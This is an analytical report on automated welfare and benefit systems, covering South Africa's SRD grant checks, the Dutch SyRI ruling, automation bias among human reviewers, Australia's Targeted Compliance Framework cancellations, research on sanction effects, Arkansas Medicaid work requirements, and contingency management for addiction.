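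Suppose an unemployed woman borrows R700 from her sister for a funeral. SASSA rejects her application because the deposit exceeds R624, and tells her roughly why. She can appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but the tribunal cannot consider evidence that she did not give SASSA when she applied, and the application form had no place to upload any. She therefore cannot submit a letter from her sister to show that the money was a loan. The tribunal sees only the same R700 deposit, so it has no basis for a different decision.

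Both sides accepted that the databases were also unreliable, because people stayed listed as, for example, students or recipients of unemployment insurance after they no longer were. The government argued that applicants should keep their own records up to date, which Judge Twala called absurd. In 2021 a South African research unit had suggested that old data might cause the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

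Twala ruled that "income" means money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and that other financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it. He struck down the two automated checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala found the checks inaccurate and also concluded that the government used them to keep down the number of recipients. He pointed out that it budgeted for 10.5 million people although it estimated that 18.3 million were eligible.

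The National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available for a grant of this size, and argued that a wider appeal could correct its mistakes. This is a serious argument, since staff cannot interview millions of applicants every month. But a deposit, like Robodebt's averages, should prompt questions to the applicant rather than settle the claim. Even with a wider appeal, applicants with no other income would have to wait for the result.

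The government appealed and told the Supreme Court of Appeal that the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Paying all 18.3 million people R370 a month would cost about R81 billion a year. The larger figure presumably includes the increases in the grant and the income limit that Twala also required, so it does not show what a fair check alone would cost. The court heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that three months later the court had not ruled, and the government was holding back its plan for a permanent income grant until it did. Roberts (2026) reports that the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and the rejection of 99% of appeals.

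### What European courts require

The Dutch system SyRI linked records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud, before anyone had made a decision about them. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, and did not automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it, but it objected that nobody outside the government could verify whether the intrusion was proportionate.

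The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a more specific rule, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. An organization might try to avoid the rule by having software produce a score and an employee sign the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

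The court described the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and understandable account of how the check had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the company that ran the check claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

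Both cases involved private companies, but the regulation also covers welfare agencies. National law can permit fully automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. It is harder to say what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A caseworker who approves 200 flags in an afternoon probably draws strongly on the scores, but one who opens a file because of a high score, investigates for a week and finds nothing does not.

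### Whether human reviewers catch a wrong score

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair system or a discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

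Doctors also follow bad advice. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases each, with advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was always right. Some of this gap may reflect the help that good advice gave the second group. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the computer's suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%.

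Evidence from public services is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines an American child protection hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could do this because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

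The Michigan figures fit this mixed picture. Suppose investigators received the same mix of cases as MiDAS, in which 85 of every 100 findings were wrong, and confirmed all 15 correct ones. To reach a 44% error rate, they must have also confirmed about 12 of the wrong ones and dismissed the other 73. They would have caught 86% of the errors, but nearly half of the findings they confirmed would still have been wrong. The real mix was probably different, and staff could apply the same decision rules as the software, so investigators may have caught a much smaller share of the errors. But the calculation shows that when most flags are wrong, even a reviewer who catches most of the errors can still confirm many false findings.

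Office procedures can also discourage disagreement. CSG proposed that Michigan's examiners review each of MiDAS's recommendations, which was better than what the agency did. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, while one who agreed could move on. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that agencies should test how staff use risk scores as well as whether the model is accurate. Britain hides the score from staff who assess benefit advances, which is one sensible precaution.

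### Low appeal rates and the fear of cheats

A low number of appeals is not reliable evidence that an agency's decisions are right, though agencies sometimes treat it that way. Michigan's broader review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and about 70% of the findings against them were wrong, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Among people who did appeal, the state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld, as Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. Those who appealed may have had somewhat stronger cases, but most of those who did not appeal had good cases too.

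A high rejection rate on appeal is just as hard to interpret. If South Africa's tribunal rejected 99% of appeals, nearly all the original decisions might have been correct, or the ban on new evidence might have made it almost impossible to show they were wrong. To find out, an agency has to re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions using all the available evidence.

The other common objection is that explanations help people cheat. The Dutch government told the court in the SyRI case that citizens could adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This concern is reasonable when a system selects people for checks, because organized fraudsters can submit many applications, see which ones the agency stops and adjust the next batch. Detailed reasons would speed this up.

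The risk of cheating is a poor argument for secrecy about what a person owes. The rules of entitlement are public law, and learning that the agency averaged their wages over a quarter does not help someone cheat, though it does give them a reason to look for payslips. An agency can keep the exact weights of its screening model from the public, show them to a court or regulator in confidence, and still tell each person which facts it is relying on before it takes any money. It can use evidence that it cannot reveal to decide whom to check, then base the decision on evidence that it can disclose.

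## What automated penalties do to behaviour

A sanction is meant to change what a person does next, whereas a debt notice concerns money the person has already received. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has applied such sanctions since 2018. It records whether unemployed people complete the tasks their benefits require, gives them demerit points when they do not, and suspends, reduces or cancels their payments. The government intended the financial penalties for people who persistently fail to comply without a good reason. Most of the processing is automated using fixed rules.

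### From a missed appointment to a lost payment

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the Targeted Compliance Framework. It pays private companies, known as providers, to help job seekers find work and to record whether job seekers meet their requirements. Services Australia, which pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Over two-thirds of job seekers have a provider, and the rest manage their requirements online. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the framework's steps, some of which DEWR has paused since 2024.

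Everyone starts in the Green Zone with a Job Plan, which lists tasks such as attending appointments and applying for a certain number of jobs. Someone who misses a task has five business days to give a valid reason or make up for it. If they do neither, the system suspends their payment until they do one or the other. Missing a task without a valid reason also earns a demerit, which moves the person into the Warning Zone. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review DEWR commissioned, people usually get only a reminder the first time they miss a task.

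| Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First demerit | Warning Zone; each demerit lasts six months |
| Third demerit | The provider interviews the person to check whether they can do the tasks in their plan |
| Fifth demerit within six months | Services Australia makes its own assessment of whether they can |
| Services Australia finds that they can | Penalty Zone |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment |
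| Second failure | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third failure | Cancellation, with at least four weeks before payments can resume |

If Services Australia finds that a person is unable to meet the plan, they return to the Green Zone with no demerits. Anyone who misses a job interview can go straight to the next check. A person must meet every requirement for three months to leave the Penalty Zone.

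The framework counts failures but not completed tasks. Suppose someone has two tasks a week and misses one every five weeks without a reason the provider accepts. They reach five demerits in about 20 weeks, despite completing nearly 90% of the tasks in their plan.

The three penalties add up to seven weeks' payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that, outside exceptional cases, JobSeeker Payment in 2025 was between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight. The total loss would therefore be about A$2,500 to A$2,900. The same report puts the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight, so few recipients could cover the loss from savings.

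In the year to June 2024, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people, but only 6,895 of them received a financial penalty. For the other 99%, the suspension was the only penalty. People get the withheld money back once they reconnect, so a suspension costs the government nothing and may look harmless in the accounts, but it can still make someone late with the rent.

Suspensions are also unevenly spread. DEWR figures reproduced by Deloitte imply that 34% of people with a provider had a suspension in the last three months of 2024, compared with 17% of those online. Some of this gap is expected because DEWR sends people to providers when they need more help.

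### Penalties for people who could not comply

A penalty can change behaviour only if the person could have acted differently. The framework has checks for this at three demerits, at five demerits, and when someone in the Penalty Zone misses a task. The results suggest that many people were getting demerits for tasks they could not do.

| Check | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments at five demerits, July to September 2024 | 3,820 | 51% unable to meet their plan |
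| Failures reported in the Penalty Zone, April 2022 to July 2024 | 18,170 | 27% rejected after Services Australia spoke to the person |
| DEWR's desk review of reported failures, July 2022 to July 2024 | Not published | 17–19% removed, depending on the stage |

Services Australia objected when a draft of the report described the 51% as overturned decisions. The agency assesses whether a person can meet the plan, not whether the provider was right to record each demerit. In about 60% of these cases, the main reason for finding the plan unsuitable was information the person had not disclosed before, so the provider may not have known about the problem. The 51% also covers only people with several recorded failures, so it can't be applied to all job seekers. But each of these people had already been through several rounds of warnings and demerits before anyone established that the plan was unsuitable.

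The second row, a false discovery rate, is a more direct measure of wrong reports. Medical conditions accounted for 21% of the rejections. Another 21% involved people who were confused about the requirement and, for example, turned up on the wrong day or at the wrong place. In 7% there had been no failure. In these cases, the missed task was a poor proxy for unwillingness to look for work.

The provider's interview at three demerits should have caught more of these problems. In early 2024, DEWR reviewed a set of interviews and found that in 54% of them, the provider did not follow the correct procedure for updating a person's requirements after learning that the person could not meet them. That person could then stay on the same unsuitable plan and collect more demerits.

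Job seekers had little power to correct this. Services Australia does not review demerits, and nobody can appeal against its capability assessment. In the cases the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to describe their circumstances to an officer they had never met. Providers' notes were often too thin to help. The process therefore favours articulate people, who do not necessarily have the strongest grounds for being excused.

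In the Penalty Zone, the system suspends payments immediately instead of after the usual five days. The 27% of failures that Services Australia rejected represent about 4,900 cases in which a person with an acceptable explanation faced an immediate suspension. The Ombudsman recommended giving people in the Penalty Zone the same five days. Services Australia did not accept the recommendation, saying that suspension policy is a matter for DEWR.

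Acting quickly on a missed appointment helps only if the report is right. People can connect a consequence with the appointment more easily when it comes within a day than when it comes a month later, and the same reasoning applies to reward schedules. But when more than a quarter of reports are dropped after a conversation with the person reported, many people learn from an immediate suspension only that the system is unpredictable.

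The providers who made these reports faced much milder consequences. Between July 2022 and July 2024, DEWR issued them 11 warning notices and put one on a performance improvement plan. It also asked 29 providers to explain inappropriate use of the framework, but only in the last three months of that period. It could not clearly show the Ombudsman how it used the overturn rates. When it had too little data to rate an aspect of a provider's performance, it gave a "moderate" rating by default. DEWR has since become somewhat stricter. In a review that ended in February 2025, it chose not to extend 10 of 176 licences.

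### Software that kept applying the old law

Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel the payment of someone in the Penalty Zone who failed again without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to decide whether a penalty was appropriate. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

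The officers' procedures and the software did not change, so when an officer recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the system still cancelled the payment automatically. Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the mistake partly to how DEWR wrote the amendment. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. DEWR said the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes to the process. A person took part in every one of these cancellations, but neither the procedures nor the software allowed for the decision the law required.

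First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of only 16% of people using the service over roughly the same period. If these shares are comparable, First Nations users were about 4.5 times as likely as other users to have a payment unlawfully cancelled. The software applied the same rule to everyone, so most of the difference must have arisen before the final step, in who reached the Penalty Zone and whose excuses officers accepted. The published figures do not show how much each contributed. Of all those affected, 24% had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

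Deloitte found wider problems in the software. DEWR had acknowledged three incidents that harmed at least 1,326 people and described them as IT defects. In two of them, the code worked as its designers intended, but the design did not match the policy. The third arose when staff introduced a new fault while repairing the first. Years of hard-coded fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

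These findings should be read with some caution. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in October of that year because its full report fell short of Deloitte's own quality standards. The statement it reissued in September corrected faulty citations, and Deloitte said the findings were unaffected. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) points out that the review also left out human decision-making and other agencies' systems. The central finding, that the software did not allow for discretion, matches what the Ombudsman found independently.

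DEWR stopped this type of cancellation in July 2024 but did not announce the change until February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

### Compensation and the return of cancellations

DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if someone had used the discretion properly, because a cancellation can be unlawful even when a careful officer would have made the same decision. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, at an average of roughly A$1,440. By DEWR's own assessment, using the discretion properly would therefore have changed the result in about two-thirds of cases.

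DEWR made 603 of the recommendations from its own records. It asked the other 361 people for more information, and only 54 replied. It made recommendations for 37 of those who replied and, after rechecking its records, for another 11 of the 361. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered it unfair to make people reconstruct events from up to three years earlier because of the government's mistake. Some who did not reply may have had no claim, but the low response is a poor guide to how many people had one, as with unchallenged fraud findings in Michigan.

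A second type of cancellation affected far more people. Someone whose payment is suspended has four weeks to reconnect, and the system cancels the payment if they do not. This can happen after a single missed task, without the person reaching the Penalty Zone. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that the software had used the wrong dates since December 2020, so it generally cancelled payments too early. DEWR paused these cancellations in September 2024, but errors in its processes caused another 45.

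Before the pause, the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under these rules, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). The statement also quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. This estimate doesn't measure how many people lost money they needed, because the cancellation total doesn't separate people by why they stopped responding. Some stop because they have found a job, and a cancellation a few days early may have made no difference to them. Others may have been ill or never have seen the notice.

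DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026. Under DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement will usually be enough to claim the missed benefit, and people need little evidence to claim extra losses of up to A$250. But everyone has to apply, whereas under the first scheme DEWR recommended most of the payments without asking people for anything.

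On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspending the payments of people who refuse suitable work. It says it has corrected the date calculation and that its notices now explain what people must do, by when, and how to ask for a review. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, the department's secretary, argued that DEWR has a responsibility to run the system Parliament enacted. The kind of cancellations previously made without discretion remain paused until people make the decisions, which he expected to happen in early 2027. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that these decision-makers would consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

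Welfare groups wanted the government to abolish the framework instead. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organizations said that DEWR had not answered their questions about the framework's legality, and that callers to DEWR's helpline routinely waited more than three hours. The head of the Australian Council of Social Service, one of the four, was also concerned that the government's Digital Protections Framework was not yet in place. The Antipoverty Centre published a guide to recipients' rights in the week of the restart, as The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports.

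DEWR's repairs deal with the fault it found, and four weeks is a reasonable time to respond if the notice arrives and someone answers the phone. The wait on the helpline matters because a person who has to call to keep their payment, and cannot get through, will look the same in the data as someone who ignored the notice.

Neither the Ombudsman nor Deloitte tried to measure whether the framework gets people into work. Comparing how people behaved before and after the July 2024 pause would be a weak test, because DEWR kept the pause quiet for months, most suspensions continued throughout, and the cancellations it stopped first had affected fewer than 1,000 people. Studies designed to measure how sanctions affect employment provide better evidence.

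### Whether sanctions get people into work

Sanctions might push the people who receive them to take a job, or the threat of a sanction might make everyone on the benefit search harder for work, so that few need to be sanctioned. A study that compares sanctioned people with others on the same benefit can detect only the first effect, because both groups face the threat.

The best evidence in favour of benefit sanctions comes from Switzerland and the Netherlands. In *The Effect of Benefit Sanctions on the Duration of Unemployment* (2005), Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller used Swiss records that separated warnings from penalties. People left unemployment faster after a warning, and faster still after losing money. Stricter monitoring also shortened unemployment among people who were never sanctioned, which is consistent with the threat of a sanction changing behaviour. In Rotterdam, van den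 Berg, van der Klaauw and van Ours found that a sanction more than doubled the rate at which welfare recipients moved into work (*Punitive Sanctions and the Transition Rate from Welfare to Work*, 2004).

Because these studies could not assign sanctions at random, they compared the rate at which people left benefits before and after a sanction, and used statistical models to adjust for differences in motivation that the records did not show. This method is reasonable, but it can overstate or understate the effect of sanctions. Someone who has already lined up a job may stop attending appointments, receive a sanction and then start work, so the sanction seems to have caused the move. Someone in the middle of a personal crisis may also miss appointments, and would have been slow to find work in any case.

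For *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (2013), Arni, Lalive and van Ours followed Swiss claimants into their next jobs. Warnings and sanctions both helped people find jobs sooner, but they also led more people to leave the labour force. People who had lost benefits went on to jobs that paid less and ended sooner, and on balance the sanctions reduced their later income.

A small wage difference can produce that result. Suppose a sanction makes someone take a job at £300 a week, when four more weeks of searching would have led to one at £315. They earn £1,200 during those four weeks, but then earn £15 a week less than if they had waited. Waiting would have made up the lost £1,200 after 80 weeks in the better job, not counting any benefits received during the search.

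The Swiss pattern appears across a much larger body of research. *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (Pattaro et al., 2022) reviewed 94 quantitative studies. About two-thirds were labour market studies, which consistently found that sanctions raised employment in the short term. They also found worse job quality and stability later, and more people who were neither working nor looking for work. Other studies linked sanctions to material hardship and poorer health, and a few to harm to children. The evidence on hardship is weaker than that on jobs, because most of it shows only associations, and people already in difficulty are more likely to miss appointments and so be sanctioned.

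*The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes*, a study by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, found no short-term gain from sanctioning people on Universal Credit who were expected to look for work. On average, a sanction made these claimants slower to move into work with earnings recorded in the payroll tax system, and those who did find such work earned less. The department published the study in 2023 after first refusing to release it.

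The department had justified withholding the study partly on the grounds that it did not measure deterrence. The study does have that limit, and the Swiss results suggest that deterrence can be real. But that omission is not evidence that deterrence works in Britain, and it does not help the people who are sanctioned. The study also tracked recorded earnings, which is a more demanding test than whether someone stopped claiming.

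It is not certain why the British result differs from the Dutch and Swiss ones, since the benefits, penalties and claimants all differ. One plausible explanation is that a mild penalty focuses people on finding work, whereas a severe one forces them to spend their time finding food and rent money. If so, the threat of a small, predictable sanction may achieve much of the gain with less of the harm.

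Even a real increase in job-finding may overstate the gain for the whole economy, because some people take jobs that other claimants would otherwise have got. The Commonwealth Ombudsman goes further, claiming that with Australian unemployment near the lowest rate compatible with stable inflation, most job seekers are unlikely to find lasting work however hard they try. That does not follow from the unemployment rate alone, since the rate can stay constant while many people move in and out of work. But unemployment near that level is a reason to doubt that making everyone search harder would produce an equal number of additional jobs.

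### Arkansas's work requirement

A measured behaviour can improve in three ways, and the Arkansas Medicaid experiment mostly produced the one in which people stop being counted. In June 2018, Arkansas became the first American state to remove people from Medicaid for failing to meet a work requirement. It began with adults aged 30 to 49, who had to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month unless they qualified for an exemption. Anyone who fell short in three months of a year lost coverage for the rest of that year.

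The state used existing data to exempt many people automatically. The others had to report their hours, at first only through a website that closed every night. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019.

Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states for *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas* (2019). The uninsured share of the targeted age group in Arkansas rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. The researchers found no increase in employment. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the work requirement or should have been exempt, and about a third had not heard of it.

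Because so many people already complied, the policy could change little behaviour, but it could still do a lot of damage. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 950 meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption and 50 do not. If one in ten of the 950 fails to prove it, 95 of them lose coverage. Even if the state correctly removes all 50 of the others, about two-thirds of the people who lose coverage should have kept it.

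*Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas* (2020), a second survey by Sommers and colleagues, again found no gain in employment over 18 months. Most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court ruling. Among people who had lost Medicaid, about half reported serious problems paying off medical debt, and more than half had delayed care because of the cost. Coverage fell quickly under the programme, but it did not run long enough to rule out a later effect on employment, since people may have needed more time to find work or learn the rules.

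### Automatic checks in the national requirement

The national rule takes effect by January 2027 and requires the same 80 hours a month from a much larger population. It differs from the Arkansas programme in ways that should reduce mistakes. The 2025 law behind it requires states to use reliable data they already have, such as payroll records, before they ask a person for proof. If the data do not show whether the person meets the requirement, the state must send a notice and allow 30 days for a reply while coverage continues.

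Payroll records often show pay but not hours, so the law accepts a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 times the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Someone on $15 an hour reaches that in about 39 hours. Income is a proxy for hours here, as it was for entitlement in Robodebt, but its errors mostly favour the person. Income averaging, which created false debts in Australia, can protect seasonal workers in the United States because they may use their average income over six months.

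The automatic check works best for employees with steady, recorded wages. Carers, volunteers, people paid in cash and many people with health problems are harder to find in a database, so more of them will have to send documents. States must check compliance when someone applies and at least every six months afterwards, so people repeatedly risk losing coverage over a missing form. If compliant people have a 3% chance of failing each check, and the checks are independent, about 26% of them would fail at least one of ten checks over five years (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

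The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that the requirement would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034. Early reports of people in Nebraska losing coverage over paperwork are consistent with that projection, though they come from one state in its first months. States that use the extra time before they terminate coverage could check a random sample of the people their systems would have removed to find out how many were working or exempt.

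## What trials of rewards show about changing behaviour

A work requirement takes coverage away from people who fail to show that they complied. Contingency management instead pays people when they change their behaviour and leaves their existing income alone when they don't. Clinicians use it mostly to treat addiction, especially addiction to stimulants such as cocaine and methamphetamine, for which the United States has no approved medicine.

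The patient and the clinic agree on a behaviour, such as not using cocaine. The clinic tests for it two or three times a week and gives the patient a small reward as soon as a test shows success. The reward usually grows with each consecutive success and returns to its starting value after a lapse. *Contingency Management* (Higgins and Petry, 1999) defines the method broadly enough to include punishment for unwanted behaviour, but in the trials described here the clinics only gave or withheld rewards.

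### What a clean test earns and what a lapse costs

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Contingency Management for the Treatment of Substance Use Disorders* (2023) describes a typical session. A clinician asks about cravings and drug use since the last visit, then runs a rapid test. If the result is negative, the clinician hands over the voucher and asks how the patient plans to spend it. If it is positive, the clinician withholds the voucher that day and reminds the patient of the next appointment.

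The clinic pays at once because people value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. In one common model, a reward of amount A that arrives after D days feels worth:

A / (1 + kD)

The number k is larger for more impatient people. With k = 0.1, a $20 voucher feels worth about $12 if it comes in a week and about $5 if it comes in four weeks. Some evidence suggests that people with addictions discount more steeply than others. A drug takes effect within minutes, while many benefits of quitting take months to arrive, so a small payment today may influence a patient more than the prospect of better health next year.

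A classic voucher schedule pays $2.50 for the first clean urine sample and raises the payment by $1.25 for each one after that, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. With three tests a week for 12 weeks, a patient who never lapses earns $877.50 in vouchers and $120 in bonuses, or $997.50 in total. This is close to the $1,000 that the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services gives as the typical maximum for voucher programmes.

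Suppose a patient gives 18 clean samples and then a positive one. The patient keeps the $296.25 already earned but misses the $25 that a clean 19th sample would have paid, and the next clean sample pays only $2.50. Some programmes soften this reset. *Decision-Making by Patients With Methamphetamine Use Disorder Receiving Contingency Management Treatment* describes a South African clinic where patients returned to their earlier place on the schedule after three clean tests in a row. The table shows what the lapse costs with and without such a rule, if all the other samples are clean.

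| Result over 36 tests | Total earned | Cost of the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| No lapse | $997.50 | – |
| One lapse at test 19, earlier level restored after three clean tests | $821.25 | $176.25 |
| One lapse at test 19, no restoration | $558.75 | $438.75 |

A lapse at the first or last test would cost the patient only $56.25. The reset is meant to protect a long run of abstinence by making it expensive to break. But without restoration, the reward for the next clean test is smallest just after a lapse, when the patient may most need a reason to come back.

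A false positive triggers the same reset as a real lapse. If the false-positive rate were 1%, about 30% of patients who never used the drug would have at least one wrong reset in 36 tests (1 − 0.99³⁶). Frequent testing therefore needs a very accurate test, or a quick way to repeat a disputed one.

Other programmes use prizes to keep costs down. For each clean test, the patient draws tickets from a bowl of about 500. Around half carry only a message such as "good job", most of the others are worth $1, and one is worth $100. The number of draws can grow with each consecutive clean test. A patient who never lapses can expect $250 to $450 over 12 weeks, much less than with vouchers. Direct comparisons of the two methods have nevertheless found no difference in outcomes.

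### The effect during treatment and afterwards

Pfund, Ginley and colleagues (2024), in *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders*, reviewed five meta-analyses, which together pooled the results of 84 studies with 11,000 participants. They rated three of the five as low or critically low in quality and took their main figures from the other two. At the end of treatment, contingency management had increased abstinence by d = 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64).

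Cohen's d is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups, divided by the standard deviation. If outcomes follow a bell curve, d = 0.54 means that about 71% of treated patients did better than the average patient in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. This is a substantial effect for a behavioural treatment of addiction.

Most of the effect disappeared after the rewards stopped. At follow-up, the same review found d = 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16), which means about 53% of treated patients did better than the average comparison patient.

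Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) sound more optimistic in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*. They pooled 23 randomized trials that tested patients' urine up to a year after the rewards ended, and concluded that the treatment has a long-term benefit. Treated patients' odds of abstinence were 1.22 times those of comparison patients (1.01 to 1.44). If 30% of comparison patients were abstinent, about 34% of treated patients would be.

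The results of the two reviews differ less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 1.22 converts to d = 0.11 under a standard formula, which multiplies the ratio's natural logarithm by √3/π. The gap between 0.11 and 0.08 could easily come from the choice of trials and outcomes, and both confidence intervals reach almost to no effect. It is therefore accurate to call the benefit "lasting", but what remains is around a fifth of the benefit patients had at the end of treatment, and possibly less.

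In nearly half of Ginley and colleagues' comparisons, the control group received a structured therapy, which may have had lasting benefits of its own. So a small difference between the groups at follow-up does not mean that the patients who received rewards went back to where they began.

The results were less hopeful in a third review, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021), which examined 74 trials with patients on medicines such as methadone. Rewards increased abstinence by d = 0.58 during treatment, but the effect after the rewards stopped was d = 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.21). Only seven of the trials supplied follow-up data, so a small lasting benefit or harm is still possible.

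Longer programmes may have more lasting effects. Ginley and colleagues tested 18 features of the trials, such as reward size and frequency, and found that longer treatment was associated with more abstinence later. But if none of the 18 had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would still be 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The finding is a reason to test longer programmes directly.

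The effects of rewards tend to fade, but smoking may be an exception. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services cites an analysis of 30 trials in which smokers who received rewards were 50% more likely to have quit by six months. Pregnant women who received them were more than twice as likely to be smoke-free six months after the birth.

The value of a short programme depends partly on how long its effect lasts. Recovery Research Institute's *Rewarding recovery* describes an economic model of treatment for methamphetamine use. In a version of the model where everyone went back to the drug as soon as the rewards stopped, a 24-week programme still seemed worth its cost, but a 12-week programme seemed much less worthwhile.

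Figures from ordinary clinics can look better than trial results. By 2023 the American health service for veterans had given the treatment to more than 6,300 people, and over 90% of their nearly 82,000 urine samples were clean. They gave about 13 samples each, while a 12-week programme with two tests a week would collect 24. Some veterans were probably still in treatment or being rewarded for attendance rather than for clean samples, but others must have dropped out. Patients who stay away give no positive samples, so many trials count a missed test as positive.

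### How large the rewards need to be

Carla Rash and colleagues reviewed 112 published programmes that rewarded drug-free urine tests. According to Psychiatric News' *Study Derives Optimal Payment Incentives for Contingency Management* (2025), the programmes with medium to large effects offered an inflation-adjusted median of $128 in vouchers or $55 in prizes a week, or $1,536 and $660 respectively over 12 weeks. For comparison, methadone treatment costs an estimated $126 a week.

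Rash and colleagues call these figures starting points. Successful programmes might have worked just as well with smaller rewards, so the median among them does not show that a smaller reward would fail. Bolívar and colleagues provide better evidence for larger rewards. They found that trials with higher maximum earnings tended to have larger effects, though the trials also differed in their patients and clinics.

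American funding rules long kept rewards far below this level. Federal grants allowed only $75 per patient per year until 2025, when the limit rose to $750, according to UConn Today's *Increasing Contingency Management Incentives Will Help More Patients Recover from Addiction*. At $128 a week, $750 runs out in the sixth week of a 12-week programme.

### Fewer deaths among veterans

Abstinence from one drug is a proxy for what patients and clinicians want, which includes staying alive. A 2025 study used the health records of 138,280 veterans with stimulant addiction to compare 1,481 who started contingency management with 1,481 similar veterans who did not. The University of Michigan's *Fewer deaths seen among veterans in incentive-based drug recovery* reports that 27 treated veterans died within a year, compared with 46 in the other group, a 41% lower risk.

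If the treatment caused the whole difference, it prevented about 13 deaths per 1,000 patients in a year, a very large benefit for rewards that averaged around $200 per veteran. But few patients died, and a rough calculation from the counts alone gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 6% to 63% lower risk.

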